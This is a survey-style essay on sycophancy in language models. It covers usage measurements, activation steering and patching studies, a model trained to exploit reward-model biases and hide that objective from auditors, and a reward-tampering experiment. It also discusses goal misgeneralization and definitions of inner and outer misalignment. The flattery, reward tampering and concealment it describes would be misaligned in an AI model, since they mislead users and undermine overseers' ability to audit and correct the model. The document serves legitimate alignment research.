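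The guidance study is the most informative because it measures how often sycophancy occurs in real use. Anthropic sampled a million conversations from its Claude website and kept about 639,000 from different users. It used an automated classifier to identify roughly 38,000 in which users asked what they should do in their own lives. It then used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge whether Claude had been willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoken frankly.

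The overall rate was 9%, but it varied widely by topic. Claude was sycophantic in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. Relationships made up 12% of guidance conversations, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones. In some relationship conversations, Claude agreed that the user's partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side. In others, it helped users read romantic intent into ordinary friendliness.

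Anthropic found sycophancy in 18% of conversations where users pushed back, compared with 9% of those where they did not. Users also pushed back more often about relationships, in 21% of conversations compared with an average of 15% for other topics. But this explains little of why the sycophancy rate for relationships is 16 percentage points above the overall figure. Pushback in six more conversations per hundred, each nine points more likely to be sycophantic, would raise the rate by only about half a point. Users' one-sided stories seem a likelier cause, unless pushback affects Claude far more strongly in this area.

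The study's grader is a weakness because it is a Claude model and may miss the same flattery that other Claude models produce. Humans checked some of its grades, but only on conversations that users had chosen to share. The rates are per conversation, not per reply, so they are not comparable with OpenAI's.

Anthropic used the patterns it found to write artificial relationship conversations to train Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. For each conversation, the model wrote two responses, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's written principles. Sycophancy then fell in relationship guidance and in other areas of guidance. Many other things had changed between model generations, and Anthropic says it cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the new data.

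Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more likely to give "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing.

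## Whether sycophantic models pursue approval as a goal

Anthropic's scores can show that Claude Opus 4.7 gives in less often than Opus 4.6, but not whether either model agrees with people out of habit or because it has approval as a goal. The difference would matter most in situations that nobody has tested. A model that agrees out of habit should behave roughly as training shaped it to, whereas a model with approval as a goal might find ways of getting approval that its developers never saw.

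### What each hypothesis predicts

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, Anthropic, 2025) defines a model as having an objective if its behavior is consistent with pursuing that objective in a wide variety of settings, including settings that were not part of its training. This definition does not require the model to represent the objective internally or search for ways to achieve it. A model could therefore have approval as a goal in this sense without being a mesa-optimizer.

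A chat model that seeks approval might act on what it expects the user to like or on what it expects a reward model to score highly. When a user hopes to hear that India grows the most rice, saying so would usually fit both expectations, but the two would conflict if the model had learned that reward models favour corrections.

| Test | Habit of agreeing | Goal of approval |
|---|---|---|
| The user is wrong, and the model has learned that whoever rates it likes corrections | Still agrees | Corrects the user |
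| The model reads about an unfamiliar way to please its rater | Carries on as before | Starts doing it |
| Researchers alter the model's internal estimate of what the rater likes | No such estimate, or little effect on the reply | The reply changes to match |
| Researchers look for planning | Nothing to find | Possibly a comparison of candidate replies by expected approval |

The tests need to control for helpfulness and suggestibility. Any helpful model will supply corrections if a user asks for them, so researchers should present the rater's tastes as a background fact and not as a request. A suggestible model might adopt any preference it reads about, so researchers should also check whether it responds equally to the tastes of people who don't rate it.

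Most researchers who study the internals of sycophantic models have asked the narrower questions of where in the network they can detect sycophancy and whether changing the network there reduces it.

### Finding a direction and steering with it

While a model reads and writes, it holds a long list of numbers for each token, its activations, which every layer of the network updates. To find a *direction* for a behaviour, researchers record activations from examples with and without it and subtract the averages:

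w = average with the behaviour − average without it.

Suppose the activations consisted of only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) when the model agrees with a false claim and (1, 1) when it doesn't. Then w, the difference between these averages, is (2, 0), so only the first number affects the score. A new example with activations (2.5, 4) scores 2 × 2.5 + 0 × 4 = 5, while (1.2, 4) scores 2.4. If the direction tracks the behaviour well, unseen examples of the behaviour will score higher than other examples. Training a linear probe, as Papadatos and Freedman did, is another way to find a direction.

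A high score could still reflect something that accompanies sycophancy without affecting it. The sycophancy direction of Yang and colleagues, for example, seemed to respond partly to cheerful writing about people. Researchers therefore also try *steering*, which adds a multiple of the direction while the model is writing:

new activations = old activations + αw.

If a positive α makes the model more sycophantic and a negative α makes it less sycophantic, the direction affects the behaviour. Researchers should also try adding a random direction of similar size, because any disturbance might change some answers.

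In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) show why the steering test is needed. To study capitulation, they asked two small models factual questions and followed up with "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" In Gemma-3 4B, a probe on the residual stream (the running total to which every layer adds its output) identified capitulation with 99.6% accuracy, but steering there had almost no effect. Steering worked better in the *attention heads*, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The table shows the percentage of correct answers each model abandoned.

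| Condition | Gemma-3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 40.7 | 51.7 |
| System prompt asking for truthfulness | 40.7 | 37.5 |
| Random direction in the heads | 45.1 | 42.7 |
| Sycophancy direction in the heads | 34.4 | 25.0 |
| Sycophancy direction in the residual stream | 41.2 | 44.2 |

The effect in Llama is large, even though a random push also helped by nine points. The effect in Gemma is less certain. If the test used about 164 questions, as the percentages suggest, steering cut the number of abandoned answers from 35 to 31.

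One of the steered replies suggests that apologizing and changing the answer are separate behaviors. Asked whether *T. rex* lived closer in time to *Stegosaurus* or to humans, the unmodified Gemma correctly answered humans, but when challenged it apologized and switched to *Stegosaurus*. The steered version told the user "You are absolutely correct to question me!" and apologized just as fully, but repeated its original answer of humans.

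*From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (2024) compared how attention heads attend to the words of a challenge, and tested the heads it picked out by disabling them. In Genadi and colleagues' later study, the heads that best predicted capitulation mostly attended to the user's objection and to the model's own apology. Part of what these heads pick up may be that the reply has already begun with an apology, which would make a retraction the natural way to continue.

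### How a user's opinion reaches the answer

*Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, September 2026) traces the process of deference in more detail. The researchers used multiple-choice science questions that a model answered correctly on its own but got wrong when the user wrote, for instance, "I believe the answer is (B)". They ran each question with and without the opinion, then used a method called *patching*, copying activations from the plain run into the run with the opinion, one layer at a time. If copying one layer's activations restores the correct answer, the opinion was acting through that layer.

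They measured the effect by how far the correct answer led the user's answer:

recovery = (lead after patching − lead with the opinion) / (lead without the opinion − lead with the opinion).

Suppose China leads India by 3 in the plain run and trails by 1 when the user suggests India. If patching a layer gives China a lead of 1, recovery is (1 + 1)/(3 + 1), or one half.

Chen and colleagues used a control run to separate the effect of the opinion from the ordinary process of settling on an answer. They left out the opinion and swapped the letters of two options, so that the correct answer moved from D to B, for example. In Llama 3.1 8B, patching affected the control run only from layer 17 onward, where the model's eventual answer also first became readable. In the run with the opinion, patching began to help at around layer 12, so the opinion was present several layers before the model settled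 on an answer.

In Llama, a small number of attention heads in the earlier layers carried information about the user's opinion. Disabling a few of these "opinion heads" removed most of the model's deference and barely affected its accuracy on plain questions. In the other two models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, this information was spread over more heads.

The heads were doing more than copying a letter. Eight of the ten most important ones were also in the top ten when the questions had no lettered options, when the user proposed the wrong answer only after the model had replied, and when the user described the answer without naming it. For example, the user described hydrogen as "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars".

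The overlap fell to four in ten when the user only asked "Are you sure?" Several of the attention heads that mattered in this case encoded the model's original, correct answer, and Chen and colleagues infer that these heads suppress it. GPT-4 may have abandoned its answer, "China," in a similar way.

In this account, the user's opinion enters the model's processing early and biases which answer the model retrieves. No step estimates how pleased the user will be, so a habit is enough to explain the result. However, a model that pursued approval as a goal would also have to register the user's opinion before acting on it, so disabling the heads that carry the opinion would make that model less deferential too. Chen and colleagues show how the opinion enters the model's processing but not why it then has so much influence.

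The setup also gave the model little opportunity to plan. Each prompt ended with the words "I believe the answer is (", so the model only had to produce a letter. A model that writes out its reasoning, or advises someone over many turns, has more opportunity to work out what would please the user.

### Agreement and praise

If models flattered users to win approval, one might expect praise and agreement to have a common source. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) looked for directions in the model's activations for three behaviours: agreeing with a false claim, agreeing with a true one, and praising the user. They used simple arithmetic (such as 18 − 12) and facts that the model knew, and the user gave either the right answer or a wrong one.

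In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for agreeing with true claims and agreeing with false claims were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat in the last layers. The direction for praise was not very similar to either in any layer. Steering toward agreement with false claims increased that agreement by an average of 16.6 percentage points across the layers and changed the other two behaviours by about one point at most. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering toward praise increased praise by 38.8 points, with a side effect of 7.9 points on the other behaviours.

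The separation of praise from agreement is convincing. The steering evidence that true and false agreement are separate is weaker than it looks, because the unsteered model already agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones. A single direction for "agree with the user" would have given the same results. Steering toward agreement would raise false agreement while true agreement stayed at its maximum, and steering away from it would lower true agreement while false agreement stayed near zero. Vennemeyer and colleagues also ran a harder test with questions about common misconceptions, where nearly half of the unsteered answers endorsed the user's false claim. Steering along the false-agreement direction still changed the target behaviour 4.5 times as much as the others, and steering along the true-agreement direction changed it 2.9 times as much.

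It is also unclear what the false-agreement direction represents. Examples of true and false agreement differ in whether the user is right, so the direction may partly track the model's knowledge that the claim is false. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how it relates to honesty and deception. Genadi and colleagues compared their own sycophancy direction with a truthfulness direction and found only limited overlap. Steering toward truthfulness made Gemma's answers more accurate but did not make it capitulate less.

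Finding separate directions for different sycophantic behaviors is some evidence against a single drive for approval, but it cannot rule one out. A salesman may smile and offer discounts to make a sale, and he could still offer discounts if something stopped him smiling. Similarly, steering may change how a model praises people without changing whatever leads it to praise them.

### A sycophantic character in the base model

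Sycophancy also corresponds to a direction in the activations of models that haven't been trained as assistants. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) examined 17 checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-3 7B. A *persona vector* is the direction for a character trait. Runjin Chen and colleagues developed the method for finding these vectors in 2025, for instruction-tuned models. A model writes some replies when told to show the trait and others when told to show its opposite. A second model discards replies that are incoherent or don't fit the instruction, and the vector is the difference between the average activations of the two remaining groups.

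Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues had them continue descriptions of a character called Alex. Persona vectors first became usable after about 0.22% of pretraining. They may exist earlier, because the method only works once a model can write coherently. The early vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, but adding them to the finished chat model still made it express the corresponding trait more.

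No rater had expressed a preference at that point, so rewarding approval cannot have created this direction. A model that learns to predict stories and conversations presumably has to represent flatterers, along with bullies and comedians. Preference training could later make the assistant more like a flatterer without building anything new.

Flatterers in stories often want something, and an assistant that imitates one might also imitate that desire, adapting its methods as the character would. This possibility lies between a habit and a goal that training created from scratch, and steering would not distinguish it from a habit of agreeable phrasing. The Alex continuations are little help, because the judge rarely found emotional validation in the ones used for the sycophancy vector, though chat assistants commonly flatter people by validating them.

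Steering along the sycophancy vector had a smaller effect after DPO, which Moskvoretskii and colleagues interpret as DPO suppressing the trait. But they measured the effect as a rise from the model's unsteered level of sycophancy, and that rise would also shrink if DPO had increased the unsteered level. Blank and colleagues found that DPO made the same 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 much more likely to capitulate, so it seems unsafe to infer from the smaller effect that the model became less sycophantic.

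### Why steering cannot settle the question

Successful steering shows that a direction influences behaviour, but the direction could have several roles. In a model with a habit, it might set how strongly an objection triggers a retraction. In a model with approval as a goal, it might represent how pleased the user is expected to be, how much weight pleasing them gets, or only the final choice of words. Adding to the direction could increase sycophancy in every case. A model could also have the goal even if no direction is found, since a network could represent a goal in a form that averages and linear probes miss.

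A more informative experiment would use two raters with opposite tastes, one who likes corrections and one who likes agreement. Researchers would look for activations that track what each rater likes, rather than whether the reply agrees. They would then copy the activations for the rater who likes corrections into a conversation with the other rater. If the model then corrected false claims, its replies would depend on a representation of the rater's preference. There would be no reason to expect this change if the model simply had a habit of agreeing.

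### A model trained to please reward models

Marks and colleagues deliberately trained a model that pursues approval, which gives an idea of what to look for in sycophantic models. They began with Claude 3.5 Haiku, an ordinary chat assistant, and invented 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as scoring recipes higher for including chocolate, even where it doesn't belong, and scoring responses lower for advising people to see a doctor. They trained the model on artificial news stories, abstracts and memos that presented these biases as real, then used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to reward it for exploiting 47 of them.

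More importantly, the model exploited the other five increasingly often as SFT and reinforcement learning went on, even though nothing in that training had rewarded it for doing so. One of the five was a supposed taste for poems that end with lines about the poem itself. The only connection between these five and the many separate quirks that training had rewarded was that reward models supposedly liked them all.

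A second test introduced new biases at the time of use. The model read several news articles, one of which reported that reward models liked, say, unnecessary code blocks, and then answered a question about a different article. To allow for general suggestibility, Marks and colleagues ran the same test with articles about the tastes of other groups, such as mathematicians or academic reviewers. The score was the difference:

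score = rate of adopting reward models' tastes − rate of adopting other groups' tastes.

The score rose during the training that rewarded the 47 biases. The model showed much less of this behaviour when Marks and colleagues skipped the artificial documents but kept the rest of the training, so the behaviour depended largely on what the model had read about reward models.

The models' scores before they were rewarded for exploiting the biases are better evidence about ordinary assistants. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored near zero on the test with new biases, and so did the version that had only read about the 52 biases. So an assistant that had already been through normal chat training did not cater to reward models after learning what they favored. This is fairly direct evidence against a general goal of pleasing reward models, at least in a small model from 2024. It is weaker evidence about a goal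 of pleasing users, because the test did not cover users' preferences.

Even the specially trained model need not be a mesa-optimizer. It could have learned a rule such as "do what reward models are said to rate highly". To apply this rule, the model would have to know what reward models rate highly, but it would not have to compare possible replies. Marks and colleagues report signs that the model represents its objective internally, but they define the objective by the model's behaviour.

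They also trained the model to conceal its objective, then asked four teams who didn't know the objective to investigate the model. Three teams had access to the training data and found the objective. The quickest took 90 minutes, using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into simpler features that people can try to interpret. The fourth team could only talk to the model and failed after more than 70 hours of combined work. The task was easier than it would be with a real model, because some training documents stated outright what reward models liked, and an approval-seeking goal that grew out of millions of ordinary ratings would leave no such document.

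Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) publicly released a model of this kind in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. Researchers could use it to check the methods described above. If patching and steering give similar results on this model and on an ordinary sycophantic one, the methods probably do not detect goals.

### From flattery to tampering

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison and colleagues, 2024), an Anthropic experiment, tested whether rewarding mild sycophancy leads to worse behaviour. The researchers trained a Claude model on a series of tasks it could game, the first by telling users what they wanted to hear about politics. They then gave it a chance to rewrite its own reward function, which nothing in the earlier tasks had taught it to do. The model rewrote the function in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. A comparison model that had not done the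 earlier tasks never did.

Training on flattery evidently generalized to some tampering, so teaching a model one way to earn reward can make a very different one more likely. But a model that strongly valued reward should have tampered far more often, since it had the opportunity in every trial. The low rate is weaker evidence about whether models pursue approval, because a model that wants approval doesn't necessarily want to tamper and could seek approval entirely through what it says to people.

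### Reward as a cause and reward as a goal

People sometimes argue that models trained on approval must come to pursue it, because training selects for whatever gets approval. The alignment researcher Alex Turner disputes this kind of inference in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably chooses getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward. A person who fit this definition would rather have the pleasure of pizza without eating any than eat pizza without enjoying it.

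Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If someone rewards a robot for throwing away trash, training reinforces the parts of its network that recognize trash and pick it up. It reinforces thoughts about reward only if the robot was already acting on them. Nobody would expect a robot trained in a blue room to value blue walls. Selecting for high reward doesn't change this, because it selects equally for anything that reliably comes with reward, such as clearing up trash. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but few people treat that as their overriding aim.

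On this view, reward could have strengthened a simple tendency in GPT-4 to retract answers when users object. It would have strengthened predictions of the user's approval only if the model was already making them.

But the argument is about the numerical reward, not a person's approval. Turner expects an agent to pursue something that accompanied reward in training before it pursues reward itself. For the robot, this is a room without trash, and an obvious candidate for a chat assistant is a pleased user. His argument therefore makes it less likely that a model pursues its reward score, but leaves open whether it pursues people's approval.

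Some people also dispute the argument itself. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a later forum question, notes that the writer gwern considers reward the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments that would settle it. Turner limits his claim to policy-gradient methods, which include PPO, a common choice for RLHF.

Another reply is that language models are trained on much text about raters, rewards and AI training before any reinforcement learning starts. The robot would have to discover the concept of reward, whereas a chat model may already produce thoughts about what a rater wants, which training could then reinforce. In 2022 Turner acknowledged that he had not yet analysed how pretraining affects his argument. He also allowed that a wide range of tasks might favour thoughts about reward, since these would help on every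 task, while each specific skill would help only in its own area. Chat training has this kind of variety. One rater likes agreement, another brevity and a third jokes, so a model that could predict each rater's taste would do better than one with fixed habits.

More capable models should be better at such predictions, and many now reason in writing before they answer. A model that writes "the grader will prefer this" can represent the rating process, but why it writes this remains unclear. The phrase may be a loose way of saying that the answer is good, or an imitation of texts about AI. The model may also be pursuing a good rating as a means to some further goal. The most direct check is to change what the model has been told about the grader and see whether its answer changes, as Marks and colleagues did with their news articles.

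### Ordinary sycophancy

Habit is the better-supported explanation for deference on factual questions in small and medium-sized open models. Base models already defer, and Chen and colleagues attributed much of the deference in chat models to a few attention heads that carry the user's opinion. The best-of-N argument showed that agreement can increase without any change inside the network. None of this requires the model to predict approval. Giving in when asked "Are you sure?" also looks like a habit, though a partly separate one, and there is less evidence for it.

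Some findings are easier to reconcile with a goal of winning approval, but they do not establish one. Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour only in users whose background suggested they would reward it. A learned response to those hints, with no goal behind it, would look the same, and the researchers did not examine the model's internals. Generalization alone is not enough to show a goal either, since OLMo 3 learned to capitulate from data that contained almost no capitulation and in which no user was being pleased.

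Advice is the least understood case. GPT-4o had to find a flattering reading of an unusual story to reassure the man who had pretended to his girlfriend that he was broke. That seems to require some model of what he would like to hear, though a habit of charitable interpretation might be enough. The studies of attention heads used questions with known answers, and Vennemeyer and colleagues did not look at validation or acceptance of the user's framing. Their work on directions included a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, but Chen and colleagues traced opinions only in models with 7 to 9 billion, so the results may not carry over to the much larger models that most people use for advice.

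Researchers could run the conflict test from the start of this section on those larger models with fairly little effort. In long conversations, one user could reveal in passing that they enjoy being proved wrong, and another that they hate it. Each would then describe the same quarrel and ask who was at fault. A model with a fixed habit would side with both users about equally often. If a model sided mainly with the user who hates being proved wrong, researchers would still have to rule out ordinary tact, for example by checking whether its verdict had changed or only its wording.

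## Whether sycophancy is inner or outer misalignment

A sycophantic assistant does not do what its developers want. Whether that failure is inner or outer misalignment depends partly on the definition and partly on how training produced the behaviour. An assistant could learn in at least four ways to agree that India grows the most rice, and they don't all count as the same kind of misalignment.

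### Four routes to the same reply

In the *biased raters* route, the people comparing replies prefer those that agree with the user. The reward model learns this preference accurately, and preference optimization passes it on to the assistant. Shapira and colleagues analysed this route.

With a *faulty reward model*, the raters prefer true replies, but the reward model learns to give high scores to replies that agree with the user. This could happen if users in the rated conversations were nearly always right, since agreement would then predict the raters' choices about as well as truth would.

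With *narrow training*, the reward model scores every reply correctly during training, but the assistant agrees too readily on prompts unlike the ones it trained on.

An *early habit* is a tendency to agree that the assistant learned during pretraining or SFT, before any preference reward. The checkpoint studies found a good deal of this.

A real assistant may combine several of these. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes the general point that developers can specify a goal imperfectly and the system can also generalize badly from it.

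### The strict definition

Under the 2019 definition, only mesa-optimizers can be inner misaligned, so an assistant with only a habit of agreeing cannot be, however it acquired the habit. Only evidence that the assistant runs an internal search could change that conclusion.

Comparing the base objective with the assistant's behavioural objective instead, meaning the goal it appears from outside to pursue, may not settle the question. Hubinger and colleagues point out that even a brick arguably has a behavioural objective. For a system that runs no search, that objective may just be to do whatever the system does.

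Sycophancy without a mesa-optimizer need not be outer misalignment. Suppose that, in the narrow-training case, the reward model would score corrections above agreement on every prompt, including those not used in training. The objective is then sound, and the assistant has no internal objective that could differ from it, yet the assistant still tells people that India grows the most rice. This is neither inner nor outer misalignment in the 2019 sense. The closest term in the 2019 paper is "reward-result gap", which Hubinger and colleagues took from earlier work on reward modelling. It covers any difference between the reward model and the objective that a system's behaviour suggests, and they treat the problem of misaligned mesa-optimizers as one kind of reward-result gap.

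Under the strict definition, even an assistant that actually searches for replies that win approval can be inner aligned. If biased raters trained it, its objective roughly matches the reward, so the misalignment is outer. The same assistant would be inner misaligned if its approval-seeking came from narrow training with a sound reward.

A reader of Cotra's essay suggested that her sycophants, the models that want approval, could arise in two ways. Naive reward modelling could reward approval directly, or the objective could be well specified but approval-seeking could be easier to find in training than the intended goal. Cotra replied that she had imagined them as an outer alignment failure, assuming that developers used naive reinforcement learning from human feedback. Her reply does not rule out sycophants arising from a well-specified objective.

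### Definitions based on generalization

In *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology*, Hubinger (2020) reserved "inner alignment" for mesa-optimizers and called the broader idea *objective robustness*. Roughly, a model has objective robustness if perfectly pursuing the goal its behaviour suggests would be acceptable under the base objective. A model can lack this without being a mesa-optimizer, so the term covers the narrow-training case.

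*Clarifying inner alignment terminology* also defines outer alignment more exactly. An objective is outer aligned if every model that performs optimally on it, with perfect training and infinite data, is trying to do what people want. Infinite data would include prompts that the actual training left out. A reward model that scores trivia answers correctly but would reward flattery in personal advice is therefore not outer aligned, even if no training prompt asked for advice.

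Hubinger later used the terms more loosely. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* describes inner alignment as the problem of ensuring that models don't generalize in misaligned ways, with no mention of search. It describes outer alignment as the problem of overseeing systems smarter than their overseers. The rice exchange is hardly an outer alignment problem by that description, since anyone can look up the answer.

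*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the most detailed version of the broader idea, and one of its examples closely resembles sycophancy. An agent in a simulated 3D world earned rewards for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training, a partner that knew the order often accompanied it, and the agent learned to follow the partner, although following was never itself rewarded. When tested with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still followed, even though it could observe its own negative rewards, and did far worse than an agent moving at random.

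An assistant could learn to follow users in the same way. Suppose users state a view in 10% of training prompts and are right 95% of the time. An assistant that always adopts the user's view, and is otherwise accurate, makes a mistake on

0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5%

of the prompts. Training has little to gain by removing the habit. If users in deployment are wrong half the time when they state a view, the same assistant gets half of those answers wrong.

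Shah and colleagues say that goal misgeneralization occurs when a model is capable of the intended task in a new setting, but its behaviour there fits some other goal. A model counts as capable if a better prompt or a little fine-tuning would get it to do the task. The definition does not require the model to represent a goal or to want anything. Shah and colleagues treat mesa-optimization as one type, in which the model also searches.

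The capability requirement excludes some sycophancy. GPT-4 had already given the right answer about rice, so abandoning it could qualify. But in Yang and colleagues' conversations about logic puzzles, models conceded mostly on puzzles they could not solve, which looks more like a lack of ability. One could reply that the models were meant to avoid endorsing answers they hadn't verified, and they may well have been capable of that. A reader of *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* expected no clear divide between failures of capability and failures of objective, and the puzzles seem to support this view.

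### The four cases compared

In *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022), the alignment researcher Richard Ngo proposes classifying failures by their main cause. He calls a failure outer if that cause was incorrect training rewards, and inner if it was the network's *inductive biases*, the tendencies that determine how it generalizes from its training. Ngo suggests applying the same ideas to supervised fine-tuning and pretraining by replacing the reward with the loss.

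The table applies these definitions to an assistant that is not a mesa-optimizer. "Inner" has its broad sense in the last two columns. An early habit has two rows because the training text may or may not have contained the behaviour.

| Case | Strict definitions | Generalization (Shah and colleagues) | Main cause (Ngo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased raters | Outer | Outer | Outer |
| Faulty reward model | Outer | Outer for the assistant, inner for the reward model | Outer |
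| Narrow training, with a reward that is sound everywhere | Neither | Inner, if the assistant could have answered well | Inner, unless small changes to training would have prevented it |
| Early habit, copied from agreeable text | Outer | Outer | Outer |
| Early habit, from text without such agreement | Neither | Inner, if the assistant could have answered well | Probably inner |

Biased raters are the easiest case, since the reward favours something the developers don't want and the assistant learns it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, seems to refer to this kind of case when it lists sycophancy as a major form of reward hacking. It says the assistant optimizes against a flawed proxy and learns to agree because agreement reliably earns a high reward. That description doesn't fit a base model that already defers to users.

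A faulty reward model can make sycophancy either an inner or an outer misalignment, depending on whether one is describing the reward model or the assistant trained on it. The reward model is also a trained network, and its objective, predicting the raters' choices, was sound. It learned to reward agreement because agreement and truth went together in its data, which is a failure of generalization and therefore inner. The assistant's failure is outer because the reward it learns from favours agreement.

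It is debatable whether agreement that a model copies from human text counts as inner or outer misalignment. Predicting human text well includes predicting deference, so the pretraining loss rewards some of it. But developers don't expect that loss to describe a good assistant. They want the base model to predict text well, and it does. On this view, nothing is misaligned until later stages fail to train the deference out. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that training on a purely predictive loss yields a predictor, not an agent. If so, strict inner misalignment is also unlikely during pretraining.

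Sometimes the training text doesn't contain the behaviour. Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to be warm using replies that were supposed to keep every fact, but the models learned to accept more false beliefs. Shah and colleagues give a simpler example of misgeneralization, without reinforcement learning. They showed the language model Gopher ten sums, each with exactly two unknowns, in which the computer asked the user for the missing values before answering. Gopher then responded "What's 6?" when given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns.

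### What counts as the objective

Shah and colleagues also distinguish the *ideal* objective that designers have in mind, the *design* objective they use to build the system, and the *revealed* objective that best describes its behaviour. Outer misalignment is then a gap between the ideal and design objectives, and inner misalignment is a gap between the design and revealed objectives. The design objective is easy to identify when a programmer has written the reward as a formula, but for a chat assistant it could be the reward model's scores, the raters' wishes, or the developer's written specification of good behaviour.

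The choice changes most of the verdicts. The next table assumes that the specification forbids sycophancy and that it expresses what the developers want.

| Case | Objective = reward scores | Objective = raters' wishes | Objective = written specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased raters | Outer | Outer | Inner |
| Faulty reward model | Outer | Inner | Inner |
| Narrow training | Inner | Inner | Inner |
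| Early habit | No reward yet, so the imitation loss decides | No raters yet | Inner |

If the written specification is the objective, every case of sycophancy counts as inner misalignment, and the label no longer separates one case from another. OpenAI's guidelines already discouraged sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update, so the update would be an inner failure, even though OpenAI explained it in terms of reward signals. It also seems odd to call a document the design objective when training never used it. Some developers do have a model grade replies against written principles, but then the grades are the reward, and any difference between the grades and the principles is an outer problem.

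"Raters' wishes" is also ambiguous, since it could mean what raters chose at the time or, as Christiano proposed, what they would choose after long thought. Under the second meaning, sycophancy learned from biased raters also counts as inner rather than outer misalignment if those raters would prefer the truth on reflection.

Shah and colleagues ran into this difficulty with InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant trained on human preferences. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it gave detailed advice. They speculated that training had mostly covered harmless questions, where being informative was always right, which would make the answer a case of goal misgeneralization. But OpenAI had told labelers to put helpfulness first during training, so they might have preferred the harmful answer, in which case it would not be goal misgeneralization. One of InstructGPT's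 developers guessed that the labelers had disagreed. Shah and colleagues left the question open. The same uncertainty applies to GPT-4's apology about rice, since outsiders don't know what OpenAI's raters would have preferred.

The same paper gives a hypothetical example that is closer to approval-seeking. An AI system writes changes to software, and human programmers judge them accurately throughout its training. The system ends up pursuing clicks on the "merge" button, which accepts a change, and later steals money to bribe people to click. Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. But if the objective was the click itself, the system learned it perfectly, and the objective was at fault. Training on clicks of a thumbs-up button raises the same question of whether the objective is the click or the quality it is meant to indicate.

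Researchers' intuitions about such cases are inconsistent. In an informal quiz of more than ten full-time alignment researchers, most called a story like this one outer misalignment, but almost all called it inner misalignment when the story added that the system had been deceiving its trainers all along. They may have been reacting to whether the story focused on the training or on the system's reasoning.

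When training uses a narrow set of prompts, whether sycophancy counts as inner or outer misalignment can depend on how the reward model scores prompts outside that set. Developers can often find out by running the reward model on those prompts. If it scores agreement higher there, the failure looks outer. But a score that nobody computed during training cannot have influenced the assistant, so it is strange for the label to depend on it. Ngo avoids this problem by classifying failures by their cause.

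*On the confusion between inner and outer misalignment* describes a related disagreement about systems with a narrow job. Rewarding a question-answering system for correct answers seems right. If the system does something terrible to get easier questions, one can blame the reward for not penalizing this or training for producing a system that would do it. The same disagreement could arise over sycophancy in personal advice if the assistant's reward covered only factual questions.

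### Doubts about the division

Classifying misalignment by cause works badly when causes interact. We can illustrate this with the reward tilt of 0.20 from the earlier worked example, with β = 5. We assume that, before this tilt is applied, an assistant agrees with 10% of false claims if its SFT data is good and 30% if its SFT data is agreeable.

| SFT data | No reward tilt | Reward tilt of 0.20 |
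|---|---|---|
| Good | 10% | 23% |
| Agreeable | 30% | 54% |

The SFT data alone adds 20 points and the tilt alone adds 13, but together they add 44. The remaining 11 points appear only when both causes are present. They could be attributed to either cause, so the question of which was "primary" has no single answer.

Ngo acknowledges that the classification is rough and suggests refining it by asking how much the training rewards would have to change to prevent the behaviour. The failure is clearly outer if correcting a few examples would prevent it, and clearly inner if almost no change would. Blank and colleagues came close to running this test on capitulation in their experiments on OLMo 3. Filtering out the preference pairs most closely linked to capitulation did not help, which suggests an inner failure, but swapping the chosen and rejected replies did, which suggests an outer one.

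Ngo prefers to define misalignment in terms of a network's goals, which *Outer vs inner misalignment* describes as internal representations of outcomes that track how the network values them. On this definition, a network without such goals is neither aligned nor misaligned. If deference on factual questions is a habit, as the evidence from small open models suggests, then it isn't misalignment, even when it leads to wrong answers. Ngo is mainly concerned with more goal-directed future systems and worries that a purely behavioural definition gives too much weight to the failures of existing systems.

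A more speculative version covers models that keep learning while people use them. If new feedback could quickly change a model's goals, a failure to correct them counts as outer misalignment. Ngo leaves open whether "quickly" means ten updates or 100,000, and treats the cases as a spectrum.

Others object to using the terms for failures. Turner, in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, quotes Christiano as saying that one can't generally look at a system and label one part outer alignment and another part inner. Christiano mostly uses the terms for a two-step plan in which developers would first find an objective that captures what people want, then build a system that adopts it.

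Turner thinks the plan itself is a mistake. He compares a loss function to a chisel, which shapes a statue without having to look like one. A trainer teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may start by giving it treats for lifting its front paws. The trainer doesn't care about lifted paws, but the treats lead to the behaviour the trainer wants.

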